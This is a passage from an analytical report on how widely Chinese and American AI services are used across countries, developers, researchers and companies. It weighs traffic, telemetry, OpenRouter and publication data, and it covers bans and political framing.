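Legal barriers can also let people state a preference without giving anything up. American companies don't officially offer their chatbots in mainland China, so someone there who promises never to use ChatGPT may lose nothing by it. The promise would be better evidence of their preference if ChatGPT were easily available and more useful for their work than the alternatives.

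Surveys can also miss real changes, such as people moving only their personal questions to another chatbot. Asking people which AI they used for each of their last few tasks would catch more of them than asking which country they trust, though some would still misremember.

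## Where Chinese and American AI services are used, country by country

Unlike surveys of opinion about foreign AI, traffic data show which services people open. The widest comparison of Chinese and American services is *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), from the research organisation RAND. It uses estimates from the analytics company Similarweb to compare monthly visits to seven American and thirteen Chinese AI services in 135 countries from April 2024 to August 2025.

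### DeepSeek's surge and what followed

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Visits to Chinese services grew from 136 million in December to 763 million in February, and their share of all visits rose from 3 to 13 per cent. Visits to American services kept rising, so probably many people tried DeepSeek alongside the chatbot they already used.

By August the Chinese share had fallen to about 6 per cent, and American services had about 93 per cent. Total visits had grown to nearly 8.2 billion a month, of which Chinese services had about 490 million, roughly a third fewer than in February but more than three times as many as before R1. Even if Chinese services had kept every February visit, the growth in American use would have cut their share to about 9 per cent. The lower share therefore doesn't by itself show that users rejected DeepSeek, whether because of warnings about Chinese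 AI or for other reasons.

Services from all other countries received only 0.15 per cent of visits. Some Europeans may have wanted to avoid both American and Chinese AI, but very few users worldwide had done so by the summer of 2025, several months before the Greenland dispute peaked.

The Chinese share rose in all 135 countries. From January to August 2025 it was above 10 per cent in 30 countries and above 20 per cent in 11. The largest gains were in Russia and in parts of the Middle East, Africa and South America. The smallest were mainly in Europe, Australia, East Asia and South Asia, mostly among US allies or partners. Wang and Siler-Evans describe the countries with large gains as either developing or close to China, but that description fits too much of the world to be good evidence about the role of politics.

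Percentage points also exaggerate the contrast between countries. In Yemen the Chinese share rose from 5.1 per cent in 2024 to 35.3 per cent in 2025, and in the United States it rose from 0.4 to 4.4 per cent. The simple model of choice described earlier puts these figures on a common scale. In that model, the net advantage of Chinese AI (its advantage in quality and price, minus stigma) can be worked out from its share:

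d − s = ln(share/(1 − share))

This went from −2.92 to −0.61 in Yemen, a gain of 2.3, and from −5.52 to −3.08 in the United States, a gain of 2.4. By this measure, the appeal of Chinese AI grew about as much in the United States as in Yemen, and Yemen's share rose further because it started higher. The gap between the two countries already existed in 2024. Stigma may explain part of that gap, but so may price, habit and access.

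After R1, Chinese services tended to have a larger share in poorer countries. The correlation with GDP per person was −0.25, compared with −0.04 in 2024. This is still weak, and national income accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation between countries. The correlation remained significant after Wang and Siler-Evans controlled for each country's Chinese share in 2024 and its political freedom, as rated by the American organisation Freedom House. They conclude that economics mattered as well as political alignment, but a freedom rating is a poor measure of alignment with China. For example, Saudi Arabia is unfree but is a long-standing American partner, and South Africa is a democracy but belongs to the BRICS group with China.

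### Price, language and diplomacy

Wang and Siler-Evans considered and rejected three explanations for the pattern. The first was price. In July 2025, developers paid DeepSeek $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $2 and $8 for GPT-4.1. Chinese models typically cost between a sixth and a quarter as much as comparable American ones. But those are API prices, which most visitors to a chatbot's website never pay. All the major services had a free version, and about 98 per cent of ChatGPT's users paid nothing.

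This is a good argument against API prices as the cause, but a weaker one against cost in general. The free versions of American chatbots had limits, such as ten queries every five hours for Claude and ten every two hours for Grok, whereas DeepSeek's chatbot was entirely free, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). Someone who reaches the limit has to wait, pay or switch, and a $20 subscription is a much bigger expense in Yemen than in Norway. Cost could therefore help to explain why DeepSeek did better in poorer countries, even if hardly any of its users there knew the API prices.

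Wang and Siler-Evans counted how many languages developers claimed their models support. The counts were 119 for Alibaba's Qwen3, 111 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 102 for DeepSeek's R1 and between 50 and 75 for GPT-4.1. They concluded that Chinese developers had largely closed the gap in language support, though they acknowledged that a count doesn't measure how well a model works in each language.

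The share of South Koreans using AI rose from 25.9 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 30.7 per cent in the second. Microsoft attributes this partly to better models. On a benchmark based on the Korean university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. Microsoft also credits government policy and a craze for ChatGPT images in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company.

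The last explanation was diplomacy. Chinese embassies made 401 announcements about cooperation on AI between 2015 and May 2025, and American embassies made 304. Chinese announcements more often involved several countries at once. Wang and Siler-Evans doubt that embassies influence people choosing a free chatbot at home. Their doubt seems reasonable, but they did not test whether Chinese services gained more in countries that received more announcements.

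The study did not compare prices or language quality across countries. It showed that Chinese and American services differ little in ways most users would notice, but price and language quality could still matter in particular places. The study cautiously concludes that Chinese models spread once they were good enough, calls geopolitical alignment a "secondary factor" and leaves open what else drives people's choices.

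### What web visits leave out

Similarweb's figures don't include use through apps. Sensor Tower's app download counts show a similar pattern, and in June 2025 DeepSeek had roughly a tenth as many downloads as ChatGPT and Gemini combined. But apps could account for more of the use in countries where most people have a phone and no computer, and a chatbot built into a phone may never generate a web visit.

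The figures also leave out use through APIs and models running on private machines. Both omissions probably make Chinese AI look less popular than it is. Chinese models handled about 16 per cent of the tokens on the OpenRouter marketplace in August 2025, although that figure excluded OpenAI's newer models. Wang and Siler-Evans accept that their results describe everyday users better than developers or companies.

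VPNs, which route a person's traffic through another country, could distort the results in the other direction. A Russian who opens ChatGPT through a server in Germany may appear in the data as a German visitor. DeepSeek's share in Russia would then look larger than it is, because its users there don't need a VPN.

### Microsoft's estimates of DeepSeek's share

Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's market share in 2025 at 89 per cent in China, 56 per cent in Belarus, 49 per cent in Cuba and 43 per cent in Russia. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) lists further estimates from the same research, including 25 per cent in Iran, 23 per cent in Syria, 18 per cent in Ethiopia and 17 per cent in Zimbabwe. Microsoft estimated DeepSeek use in Africa at two to four times the level in other regions. Use was low in North America and Europe.

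The estimates start from telemetry, the data that Microsoft's software sends back about how people use their devices. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company uses anonymised telemetry to estimate the share of working-age people who use AI in each of 147 economies, adjusting for how many people have devices and for use on mobile phones. The paper acknowledges that relying only on Microsoft's data may introduce bias, since its users may not be typical. The problem is probably worst where few people own a Windows computer, because the estimate then depends heavily on the adjustments. Microsoft's report doesn't explain how the company derived DeepSeek's share from overall AI use.

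Microsoft's figure for DeepSeek's share in China looks too high, because it leaves only 11 per cent for ChatGPT and every other Chinese chatbot. Those other Chinese chatbots include Doubao, which several of the Shanghai interviewees used, and Kimi, which had more web visits than Doubao in the RAND study. Microsoft may have compared DeepSeek with only a few services, or its telemetry may miss the phone apps that Chinese people use most.

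A service with a large market share can also have few users if few people in the country use AI. AI use was low overall in Belarus and Cuba, according to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026). In a hypothetical country where 8 per cent of adults use AI and half of them use DeepSeek, DeepSeek would reach 4 per cent of adults. It would reach the same percentage in a country where 40 per cent of adults use AI and a tenth of them use DeepSeek.

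Microsoft has commercial reasons to draw attention to Chinese competition, since it sells its own chatbot, Copilot, and is a major backer of OpenAI. In its report, Microsoft calls open-source AI a possible “geopolitical instrument” that extends Chinese influence. Christakis and Raj quote a warning by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, that Chinese government subsidies let Chinese companies undercut American ones. Smith also said that ignoring AI use in Africa would be “a grave mistake”. Governments that accept these warnings may be more willing to support American AI companies abroad.

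But Microsoft also profits when customers accept DeepSeek. It barred its employees from using the DeepSeek chatbot in 2025, yet it offers DeepSeek's models on its cloud. Constantin (2026) reported in *Microsoft DeepSeek* that in June 2026 Microsoft was considering running a DeepSeek model itself to cut the cost of its Copilot Cowork product. These interests are a reason to want an independent check. Similarweb's data provide a partial one, and they also show low use of Chinese AI services in Europe and much higher use in Russia and parts of Africa.

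More recent country figures for DeepSeek are harder to find. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) does not update DeepSeek's share, but it reports that overall AI use had reached 17.8 per cent of the world's working-age population. Between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, the share of people using AI grew by 31 per cent in Iran, 28 per cent in Belarus and 25 per cent in Russia, compared with 18 per cent worldwide. DeepSeek may have contributed to the growth in these three countries. But use grew fastest of all in South Korea, by 43 per cent, and Microsoft had found minimal use of DeepSeek there.

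All the country shares predate the Chinese models of 2026, such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. If capability was the main barrier, as Wang and Siler-Evans believe, Chinese services could have a much larger share by now.

### Why high use doesn't prove goodwill

DeepSeek is popular in Belarus, Cuba, Russia, Iran and Syria, all of which have had bad relations with Washington. American AI services face restrictions in these countries, because of sanctions or the companies' own access rules, so the overlap between DeepSeek's market share and friendship with China may not reflect users' political views. A Cuban who can't open ChatGPT may use DeepSeek without having any opinion of China, or despite disliking China.

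A small addition to the model of choice shows how much this could matter. Let a be the fraction of AI users who can easily reach both American and Chinese services, and p the fraction of those people who choose a Chinese one. Everybody else has only the Chinese option. Then:

Chinese share = (1 − a) + a × p

Suppose that 70 per cent of users can reach both Chinese and American services (a), and that 20 per cent of those users choose Chinese ones (p). The Chinese share is then 30 + 14 = 44 per cent, close to Microsoft's figure for Russia. If everyone could reach both, the same preferences would give a share of 20 per cent. But a share of 44 per cent could equally come from a country with full access and a much stronger preference for Chinese AI. An analyst can't distinguish the two cases from market share alone, and would need to know what people choose when both options work, for example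 by surveying Russians who already have a VPN.

Phones create a similar problem, because people may use the assistant that came with their phone. ClickOrlando reported that, in many places, DeepSeek's use correlated with its being the default chatbot on widely available phones from Chinese companies such as Huawei. According to Christakis and Raj, some Huawei phones running the company's own operating system, HarmonyOS, come with DeepSeek preloaded or closely integrated. Chinese companies have also promoted DeepSeek in Africa through partnerships with telecoms firms.

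The correlation doesn't show how much of DeepSeek's use comes from preinstallation. Cheap Chinese phones sell well where incomes are low, and people with low incomes have more reason to want a free chatbot. Comparing Huawei and Samsung owners who live in the same city and have similar incomes would help separate the effect of preinstallation from that of income. If DeepSeek were popular only among the Huawei owners, the phone would be a better explanation than attitudes to China.

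High use of DeepSeek in Africa doesn't seem to require hostility to America either. In the polls described earlier, most Nigerians trusted both ChatGPT and American regulation of AI. Nigeria may not be typical of the continent, but Christakis and Raj also quote Bright Simons, of the Ghanaian think tank Imani, as saying that Africans can't afford very expensive AI and so have to choose Meta's Llama or Chinese models. Llama is American, so the choice Simons describes depends on cost and openness rather than nationality.

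Low use is just as hard to interpret. Microsoft attributes the minimal use of DeepSeek in Israel and South Korea to established alternatives that already meet people's needs. Both countries also have close ties to the United States, so stigma could also explain the low use. Yet when DeepSeek was new, about 1.2 million smartphone users in South Korea opened it in the fourth week of January 2025, making it the second most popular AI service there after ChatGPT, according to PBS's *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns*. In the United States, DeepSeek reached the top of Apple's app chart within days. If there was stigma in either country, it did not stop large numbers of people from trying the app.

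### What the Italian and South Korean bans did

Some governments also restricted access to DeepSeek directly. Surfshark, a VPN company, counted at least nine countries with restrictions, but only Italy's and South Korea's applied nationwide, and neither stopped all use of DeepSeek.

On 28 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and whether the data was stored in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and removed its app from the Italian app stores. On 30 January, the authority announced an immediate order limiting the processing of Italians' data and called the company's reply “entirely unsatisfactory” (Italian Data Protection Authority, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

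Italy's privacy authority announced that it "blocks DeepSeek", but the website still worked, and so did the app for anyone who already had it. Longo explains in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that Italian law required internet providers to block sites for illegal betting or copyright violations, but not for breaches of privacy. The authority wrote to an association of providers about the offence, but the providers did not block the site. The authority's order against DeepSeek was still in force a year later.

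The authority behind the Italian order had also temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023 over similar concerns about data, and it later fined OpenAI €15 million, so hostility to China alone doesn't explain the order. OpenAI made changes and the authority lifted the ban within weeks, whereas DeepSeek claimed that European law didn't apply to it.

DeepSeek was more cooperative in South Korea. On 15 February 2025 it withdrew its app from the country's app stores on the regulator's recommendation. Existing users could keep using it, according to DW's *DeepSeek* (2025). DeepSeek then published a privacy policy in Korean, introduced age checks and let people opt out of having their prompts used for training, and the app returned on 28 April.

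Other restrictions mostly cover government devices. The US Department of Defense and NASA prohibited DeepSeek, as did government bodies in Australia, Taiwan, Japan, Canada, Denmark and elsewhere. In Canada, the agency that manages computing for 43 federal departments restricted it on those departments' mobile devices. Such rules directly affect only officials at work, who can still open DeepSeek on their own phones. The rules may also deter other people, since an official ban is a strong public warning.

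### Did the bans reduce use?

DeepSeek fell from second place in South Korea to minimal use by the end of 2025. It was suspended there during the decline, but the suspension may not have been the cause. Downloads also fell in China, where DeepSeek was never suspended. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek in China Plummets to 3% Usage Rate* reported a drop of more than 72 per cent from an average of 81 million a month in the first quarter of 2025, and attributed it to delays to the next model and complaints about quality. Meanwhile, ChatGPT was getting much better at Korean.

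To estimate the effect of the suspension, a researcher would use a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change in South Korea with the change in similar countries that had no suspension. Suppose, with invented numbers, that out of every 100 people who used DeepSeek in February, 30 still used it in May in South Korea and 50 in the comparison countries. The suspension would then have cut use by 40 per cent, from 50 to 30. Looking at South Korea alone would give a loss of 70 per cent.

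Christakis and Raj argue that official action helped keep DeepSeek's share low in the West. They may be right, but they don't compare countries that restricted the app with similar ones that didn't. Europeans and Americans already had good alternatives, so many of those who tried DeepSeek in January 2025 might have gone back to them even without restrictions. Christakis and Raj also emphasise a 960 per cent rise in downloads over nine months as evidence that Western regulators failed to slow DeepSeek in the rest of the world. That figure counts downloads of its models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A ban on the chatbot app would not have stopped those downloads, so the figure is weak evidence of whether app bans work.

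The closest study with comparison countries, *Beyond Code* (2025), is about an American service. It used difference-in-differences to study Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT, and estimated that productivity in software development immediately fell by 8.7 per cent. Google searches for "VPN" rose during the ban and returned to their earlier level afterwards. The estimate includes people who got around the ban, so it probably understates the effect on those who lost access. A similar estimate for DeepSeek in Italy would also understate the effect, because people could reach its website without a VPN.

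Similarweb's monthly figures could support a similar study of DeepSeek, for example by comparing Italy with Spain and Portugal, where regulators also received complaints or opened inquiries but did not impose a nationwide ban. The study would also need app data, because Italians who could no longer download the app may have used the website instead. The ban could therefore have increased web visits even as total use fell.

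## Which models developers and researchers choose

People who build software on AI models or use them in research usually know which model they are using and can test it on their own tasks, so the model's country of origin should matter less to them than to someone choosing a chatbot from an app store. Web-traffic figures mostly exclude these people.

### Chinese models on OpenRouter

Much of the public evidence about developers comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of competing models through one API. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, mainly between November 2024 and November 2025. It was written by employees of OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The records included the model and token count for each request, but not what anyone wrote.

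Chinese open-weight models handled as little as 1.2 per cent of all tokens in a week in late 2024, and nearly 30 per cent in some weeks of 2025. The Star's *As US battles China on AI, some companies choose Chinese* dates the peak to August. The Chinese models averaged only 13 per cent over the year, slightly less than the 13.7 per cent for open-weight models from elsewhere. Closed models from outside China averaged 70 per cent.

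Aubakirova and colleagues thought that open-weight models, Chinese and other, had settled at roughly 30 per cent of use. They hadn't. By September 2026 Chinese models alone handled about 65 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens, according to a note by the broker CLSA that appeared in 新浪网's *里昂：中国AI模型占token用量份额升至约65%* (2026). But they received only 30 per cent of the money that customers spent there, and their share of requests was somewhere in between:

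| Measure | Period | Chinese models' share |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | September 2026 | about 65% |
| Requests | Week from 19 October 2026 | at least 46% |
| Dollars | September 2026 | about 30% |

The figure for requests is the total for the five Chinese developers that OpenRouter lists by name, led by DeepSeek with 26.5 per cent. OpenAI had 18.5 per cent and Anthropic 5.5 per cent.

None of these figures measures the share of users. A coding agent that reads a large program can use more tokens in an afternoon than a hundred people who ask one question each. Chinese models have a larger share of tokens than of spending because they are cheaper. If they handle 65 per cent of the tokens for 30 per cent of the money, their average token costs (30/65) ÷ (70/35) = 0.23 times as much as one from another model, which is close to the 80 per cent discount that CLSA estimates. A company that gives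 its hardest tasks to Claude and its bulk work to DeepSeek could use Chinese models for most of its tokens while spending most of its money on American ones.

Press reports of the weekly rankings can also exaggerate the Chinese lead. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that Chinese models handled 111 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026 and American models 19 trillion. These sums apparently cover only the nine most-used models, which are the only ones OpenRouter's chart names. All models on the platform handled 210 trillion tokens that week, so the Chinese share was at least 53 per cent and the American share was between 9 and 47 per cent.

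### Why OpenRouter's users are unusual

OpenRouter counts only the traffic that passes through it. It misses companies that have settled on Claude and buy it directly from Anthropic or a cloud provider, which makes Chinese models look more popular than they are. It also misses companies that run Qwen on their own servers, which makes Chinese models look less popular than they are. OpenRouter's figures don't show which effect is larger.

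The bigger problem for assessing stigma is that OpenRouter attracts people who like to compare models and switch between them. Anyone who would never use a Chinese model has less reason to join. In the 30 days to late October 2026, the third most used model on the platform was Space Bunny Alpha, with 46.9 trillion tokens. The rankings listed its developer only as "stealth", so many people were sending it work without knowing for certain which company or country it came from. Some may have guessed, and others may have come for a low price, but people who care a lot about where a model comes from would presumably want to know that before using it.

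The tasks are unusual too. In 2025 more than half of the tokens that open-weight models handled were for role-play, such as interactive stories and games. For Chinese models, role-play made up about a third of tokens, and programming and technology another 39 per cent. More than 80 per cent of all tokens on the platform were in English and about 5 per cent were in simplified Chinese, so users writing in Chinese can't explain the Chinese models' share of nearly 30 per cent.

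American companies were sending about 58 per cent of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models by July 2026, up from less than 10 per cent in early 2025, according to *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

Aubakirova and colleagues found only a weak link between price and use, as a 10 per cent lower price went with 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. This figure compares different models, and better models usually cost more, so it doesn't show how much cutting one model's price would increase its use. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost nearly 40 times as much per token as Alibaba's small Qwen 2 7B, yet handled about 9,000 times as many tokens.

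Comparing models with similar capabilities is more useful. Luong (2026) found in *Two Loops* that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored the same on an index of several benchmarks, but Kimi cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. In the simple choice model described earlier, that price gap would offset a stigma of about 1.4, nearly three times the 0.5 in the example. Some OpenRouter users could therefore dislike using Chinese AI and still choose it.

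Developers also seem to move quickly between Chinese and other open-weight models. In mid-2025, Chinese models handled most of the programming work that went to open-weight models, helped by the success of Qwen 3 Coder. By late 2025, open-weight models from elsewhere, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS, handled more than half of that work. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute these shifts to the quality of new models. Strong national loyalties would make such quick reversals less likely.

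### Downloads from Hugging Face

Download counts from Hugging Face cover some of the use that OpenRouter misses. Luong, who works for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, reported in March 2026 that Qwen was the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face. It also had the most adapted versions published by other people, at more than 100,000.

Downloading a model takes no commitment, and an automated system may download the same model again every time it starts. Publishing a derivative takes some work, so the 100,000 derivatives are better evidence that people use Qwen, although one person can publish dozens. The two figures don't separate users in China from users elsewhere, so they can't show how people in rival countries feel about Qwen.

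### Models in scientific papers

Scientific papers usually show which model the authors used and where they work. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched the full text of 21 million articles for the names of language models. Many matches did not show that a model had been used, because "solar" usually refers to the sun, not the SOLAR model, and authors often mention GPT-4 without using it. Dunivin therefore trained classifiers to judge whether an ambiguous name referred to a model and whether the authors had used that model. Another classifier removed disclosures that AI was used for tasks such as polishing the text. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

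The classifier for identifying model use agreed with its training labels 89 per cent of the time, so it misjudged some papers. These errors could create a false difference between countries only if they were more common for some countries or models than others.

About 60 per cent of the papers used models from at least two families, such as GPT and Qwen. Qwen appeared in 62 per cent of these papers in 2026. Many of them compare models, and a good comparison has to include the leading Chinese ones whatever the authors think of China. To study preferences, Dunivin looked only at papers that used a single family, because authors who pick one model for a job have turned down the others. In 2026, 22 per cent of these papers used Qwen and 44 per cent used GPT, down from 81 per cent for GPT in 2023.

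Dunivin could find a country for the first or last author of 48,129 single-family papers. A statistical model then adjusted for publication date and field, since Chinese researchers tend to work in fields where open-weight models are popular anyway. These are the adjusted shares for 2026, with closed models as the remainder:

| First or last author | Chinese open-weight | Other open-weight | Closed |
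|---|---|---|---|
| At a Chinese institution | 37.1% | 15.0% | 47.9% |
| No observed link to China | 9.2% | 18.5% | 72.3% |

In 2023 the shares for Chinese open-weight models were 2.2 and 0.3 per cent, so the gap grew from about 2 points to 28. Dunivin's statistical model assumes that the two groups' relative preferences stayed the same, so the gap in percentage points grows automatically as Chinese models become more popular with everyone. Its growth therefore doesn't show that researchers in China became more patriotic. The 2026 figures imply that papers from Chinese institutions have about six times the other group's odds of using a Chinese open-weight model instead of a closed one.

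The shares are less certain than they look, because Dunivin found a country for 77 per cent of single-family papers overall but for only 39.5 per cent of those that used Qwen in 2026. Chinese models are therefore probably more popular than the table shows, and the true gap could be larger or smaller.

### Why researchers in China choose Chinese models

Some researchers in mainland China may use Qwen only because they can't easily use GPT. The table allows a rough test of this explanation. Suppose that researchers in China have the same tastes as those elsewhere, and that blocked access alone cuts their use of closed models from 72.3 to 47.9 per cent. The other 52.1 per cent use open-weight models. If they choose among these in the same proportions as researchers elsewhere, the share of Chinese open-weight models is:

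52.1 × 9.2/(9.2 + 18.5) = 17.3 per cent

Other open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, would get 34.8 per cent. The actual shares are 37.1 and 15.0 per cent. On these assumptions, blocked access explains only about 8 of the 28 points.

The calculation may underestimate the effect of access. A researcher who wanted GPT but couldn't get it might choose the most capable substitute, and by 2026 that was often a Chinese model. But blocked access can't be a complete barrier if almost half of the papers from Chinese institutions used a closed model, unless most of those models were Chinese.

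If national preference explains the gap, it should also affect Chinese researchers who work abroad and can use American services freely. Dunivin had no data on nationality but identified papers whose first or last author had a Chinese name and no observed Chinese institution. The adjusted share of Chinese open-weight models in these papers was 15.4 per cent, 6.2 points more than in papers with no observed link to China. This difference is less than a quarter of the gap for Chinese institutions.

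A researcher's name is a poor guide to their loyalties, though. Researchers abroad with Chinese names can include people in Taiwan and Americans whose grandparents emigrated from China, while the most patriotic Chinese researchers may be more likely to stay in China. Members of this group may also use Qwen because they have collaborators in China or study Chinese texts.

Local support and language could produce the same pattern without any national feeling. Luong reports that Beijing subsidises access to models through APIs and buys licences for them. A doctoral student whose colleagues all use Qwen can copy their code and ask them for help, and may need a model that is good at Chinese. These advantages would be strongest in China and weaker for people abroad with professional ties to China.

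Dunivin can't separate these causes, but further comparisons could. American services are also restricted in Russia and Iran, so if access is the main cause, papers from those countries should also use Chinese models heavily. Researchers in Taiwan read Chinese and can use American services, so heavy use of Chinese models there would suggest that language matters more than access. Within China, the gap should shrink in papers that analyse only English text if language is the reason, but not if national preference is.

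Among papers with no observed link to China, Chinese models' share rose from 0.3 to 9.2 per cent, which is the most relevant figure for the effect of framing abroad. Researchers without such a link still chose other open-weight models twice as often as Chinese ones in 2026. Price and legal access are unlikely to explain this, since anyone can download these models free of charge. Stigma might explain it, but so might habit, because many research groups had built their methods around Llama before Qwen became popular. Llama's share of papers using a single model family fell from 12.0 to 8.6 per cent between 2025 and 2026, which suggests that the habit is weakening.

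### Did hostile statements reduce use?

Aubakirova and colleagues, Dunivin, and the RAND study of web visits did not test whether use of Chinese AI outside China fell after official attacks on it. The raw figures show no obvious lasting fall. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Z.ai on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to it, but in October 2026 Z.ai handled almost twice as many requests on OpenRouter as Anthropic. The share of American companies' tokens going to Chinese models tripled between January and July 2026, although the House chairs opened their investigation into Airbnb and Anysphere in April.

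Downloads could still rise even if official hostility reduced them. Chan and O'Brien report Sensor Tower's estimate that Americans downloaded the Kimi app about 86,000 times in the week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, a rise of 387 per cent. If official hostility had cut downloads by a fifth, they would have reached 107,500 without it, a rise of about 510 per cent.

Official statements also tend to come around the time of model releases, partly because officials pay attention to a Chinese model when it becomes popular. In July 2026, within days of K3's release, the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using “covert” methods to build it from Anthropic's Fable. The listing of Z.ai came four days before DeepSeek released R1, and DeepSeek previewed its V4 model in the same month that the House investigation began. Interest in a new model often fades after a few weeks, so use could fall after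 an official statement even if the statement influenced nobody. Moonshot also had to suspend new Kimi subscriptions because demand had nearly exhausted its capacity, and that suspension could reduce growth for a reason unrelated to politics.

Readers can easily mistake weekly changes in model rankings for political effects. In the week to 22 November 2026, the Chinese models in OpenRouter's top nine lost 6.7 per cent of their volume, while the American ones gained almost 30 per cent. The House committees' report on Chinese AI appeared that month, but volumes can also change sharply from week to week. Chu (2026), in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, reported that Chinese volume had risen by 51 per cent in a single week of October, when the platform's total grew by less than 4 per cent. If that figure also covers only the top nine, one newly popular model could account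 for much of the increase.

### An event study of official statements

An event study would compare the use of Chinese models before and after many dated statements with an estimate of what would have happened without them. Comparing countries would remove much of the effect of model releases. Developers usually release a model everywhere at once, but Americans probably hear more than Brazilians do about an accusation from the White House. With daily records from OpenRouter, researchers could estimate:

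ln(Y) = a + b + c + βD + ε

Y is the number of tokens that one model processes for customers in one country on one day, and a is the model's usual popularity in that country. b covers anything that changes the model's use everywhere on that day, such as its release or a price cut. c covers anything that changes the use of all models in one country on that day, such as a public holiday. D equals 1 for the accused developer's models in the United States after the statement, and 0 otherwise. β is the effect of the statement, so a value of −0.1 would mean a fall of about 10 per cent. ε is the unexplained remainder.

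This would work badly for K3 without a further correction. Downloads of Kimi rose by 200 per cent worldwide in the week after the release, but by 387 per cent in the United States. Researchers using the equation could mistake the extra American growth for an effect of the accusation, and that growth might cancel out a real loss. They could use earlier releases that no official attacked to measure how much faster American use normally grows, then subtract the difference. They would still miss any effect of the statement on people in other countries.

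OpenRouter also records which company runs each model. People who worry about data going to China might move from DeepSeek's own servers to an American host of the same model, while people who object to Chinese AI itself would stop using the model. A study that counted only DeepSeek's total tokens would miss the switch between hosts. Researchers should also count active accounts, because one large customer could change the token total.

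Some developers might stop using a model because they fear a ban. The Star quoted an American technology executive who worried about being caught in a “trap” if the government sanctioned Alibaba. To separate this fear from stigma, researchers could compare the effects of statements that threaten legal action with the effects of statements that only criticise. They should also track use for several months, since a company that has built a product on a model can't replace it immediately.

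Hugging Face downloads would be harder to use. Researchers would need daily counts by country, and they couldn't tell from downloads whether people who already have a copy of a model are still using it.

Detecting a small effect would take many statements. For an 80 per cent chance of finding a real effect, the number needed is roughly:

n = 8σ²/δ²

Here σ is how much the estimate for a single statement typically varies by chance, and δ is the average effect to detect. If σ is 20 per cent, detecting an average fall of 10 per cent takes about 32 statements, and detecting one of 5 per cent takes about 128. Researchers could measure σ by running the same analysis on dates when no official said anything about Chinese AI. They would have to count statements made only days apart as one event, because their effects overlap.

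## How companies and governments decide on foreign AI

A programmer on OpenRouter can change models in an afternoon. In a large company, engineers may need approval from lawyers, security staff and executives, who have at least four possible reasons to turn down a foreign model:

| Motive | What the company fears | What could remove the fear |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Using the model would break a law or a contract | A change in the rule, or a way of using the model that complies |
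| Data security | Outsiders could see its data | Running the model on servers it trusts |
| Fear of being cut off | A developer or government could end its access | A downloaded copy, or a second supplier |
| Reputation | Customers, investors or politicians could object | Keeping the use quiet, or a change in public opinion |

Any of these motives can lead a company to reject the same model, so a rejection alone doesn't show which one was responsible. Knowing what the company would accept instead helps identify the motive. A company that worries only about its data will accept a Chinese model running on its own servers, but one that worries about its reputation won't, unless it expects nobody to find out. Reputation is the motive closest to political stigma, but geopolitical framing can strengthen the others too, for example by persuading legislators to pass a ban.

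### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

In November 2026 the two House committees published the results of their seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, provided documents and briefed committee staff, according to IANS.

Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and the company had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere made Composer 2 by training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 further on code (Constantin, 2026, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*).

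These numbers don't show how much the companies depend on Chinese AI. DoorDash's 25 model families imply total running costs of at least $125,000, which is very little for a company of its size. DoorDash could be using these models for most of its AI work or hardly any.

Airbnb's stated reasons for relying on Qwen in 2025 were cost and speed, according to MeriTalk. After the investigation began, Airbnb said that its AI activity ran overwhelmingly on American models, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. Both this statement and its chief executive's earlier remark about “relying a lot” on Qwen could be true if Airbnb uses Qwen mainly for customer support and American models for nearly everything else. But Congress was asking questions by then, which gave the company an obvious reason to stress its American suppliers.

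The chairs used strong geopolitical framing. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) announced the findings under a headline about China trying to get American companies “addicted” to its models. In their foreword, they compared Chinese AI to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was affordable and worked, and which Congress later paid $5 billion to replace. The chairs did not portray the three companies as unusual offenders, and the committees called the cases “illustrative, not exhaustive”. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), based on roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages, found no allegation that any of the companies had broken the law.

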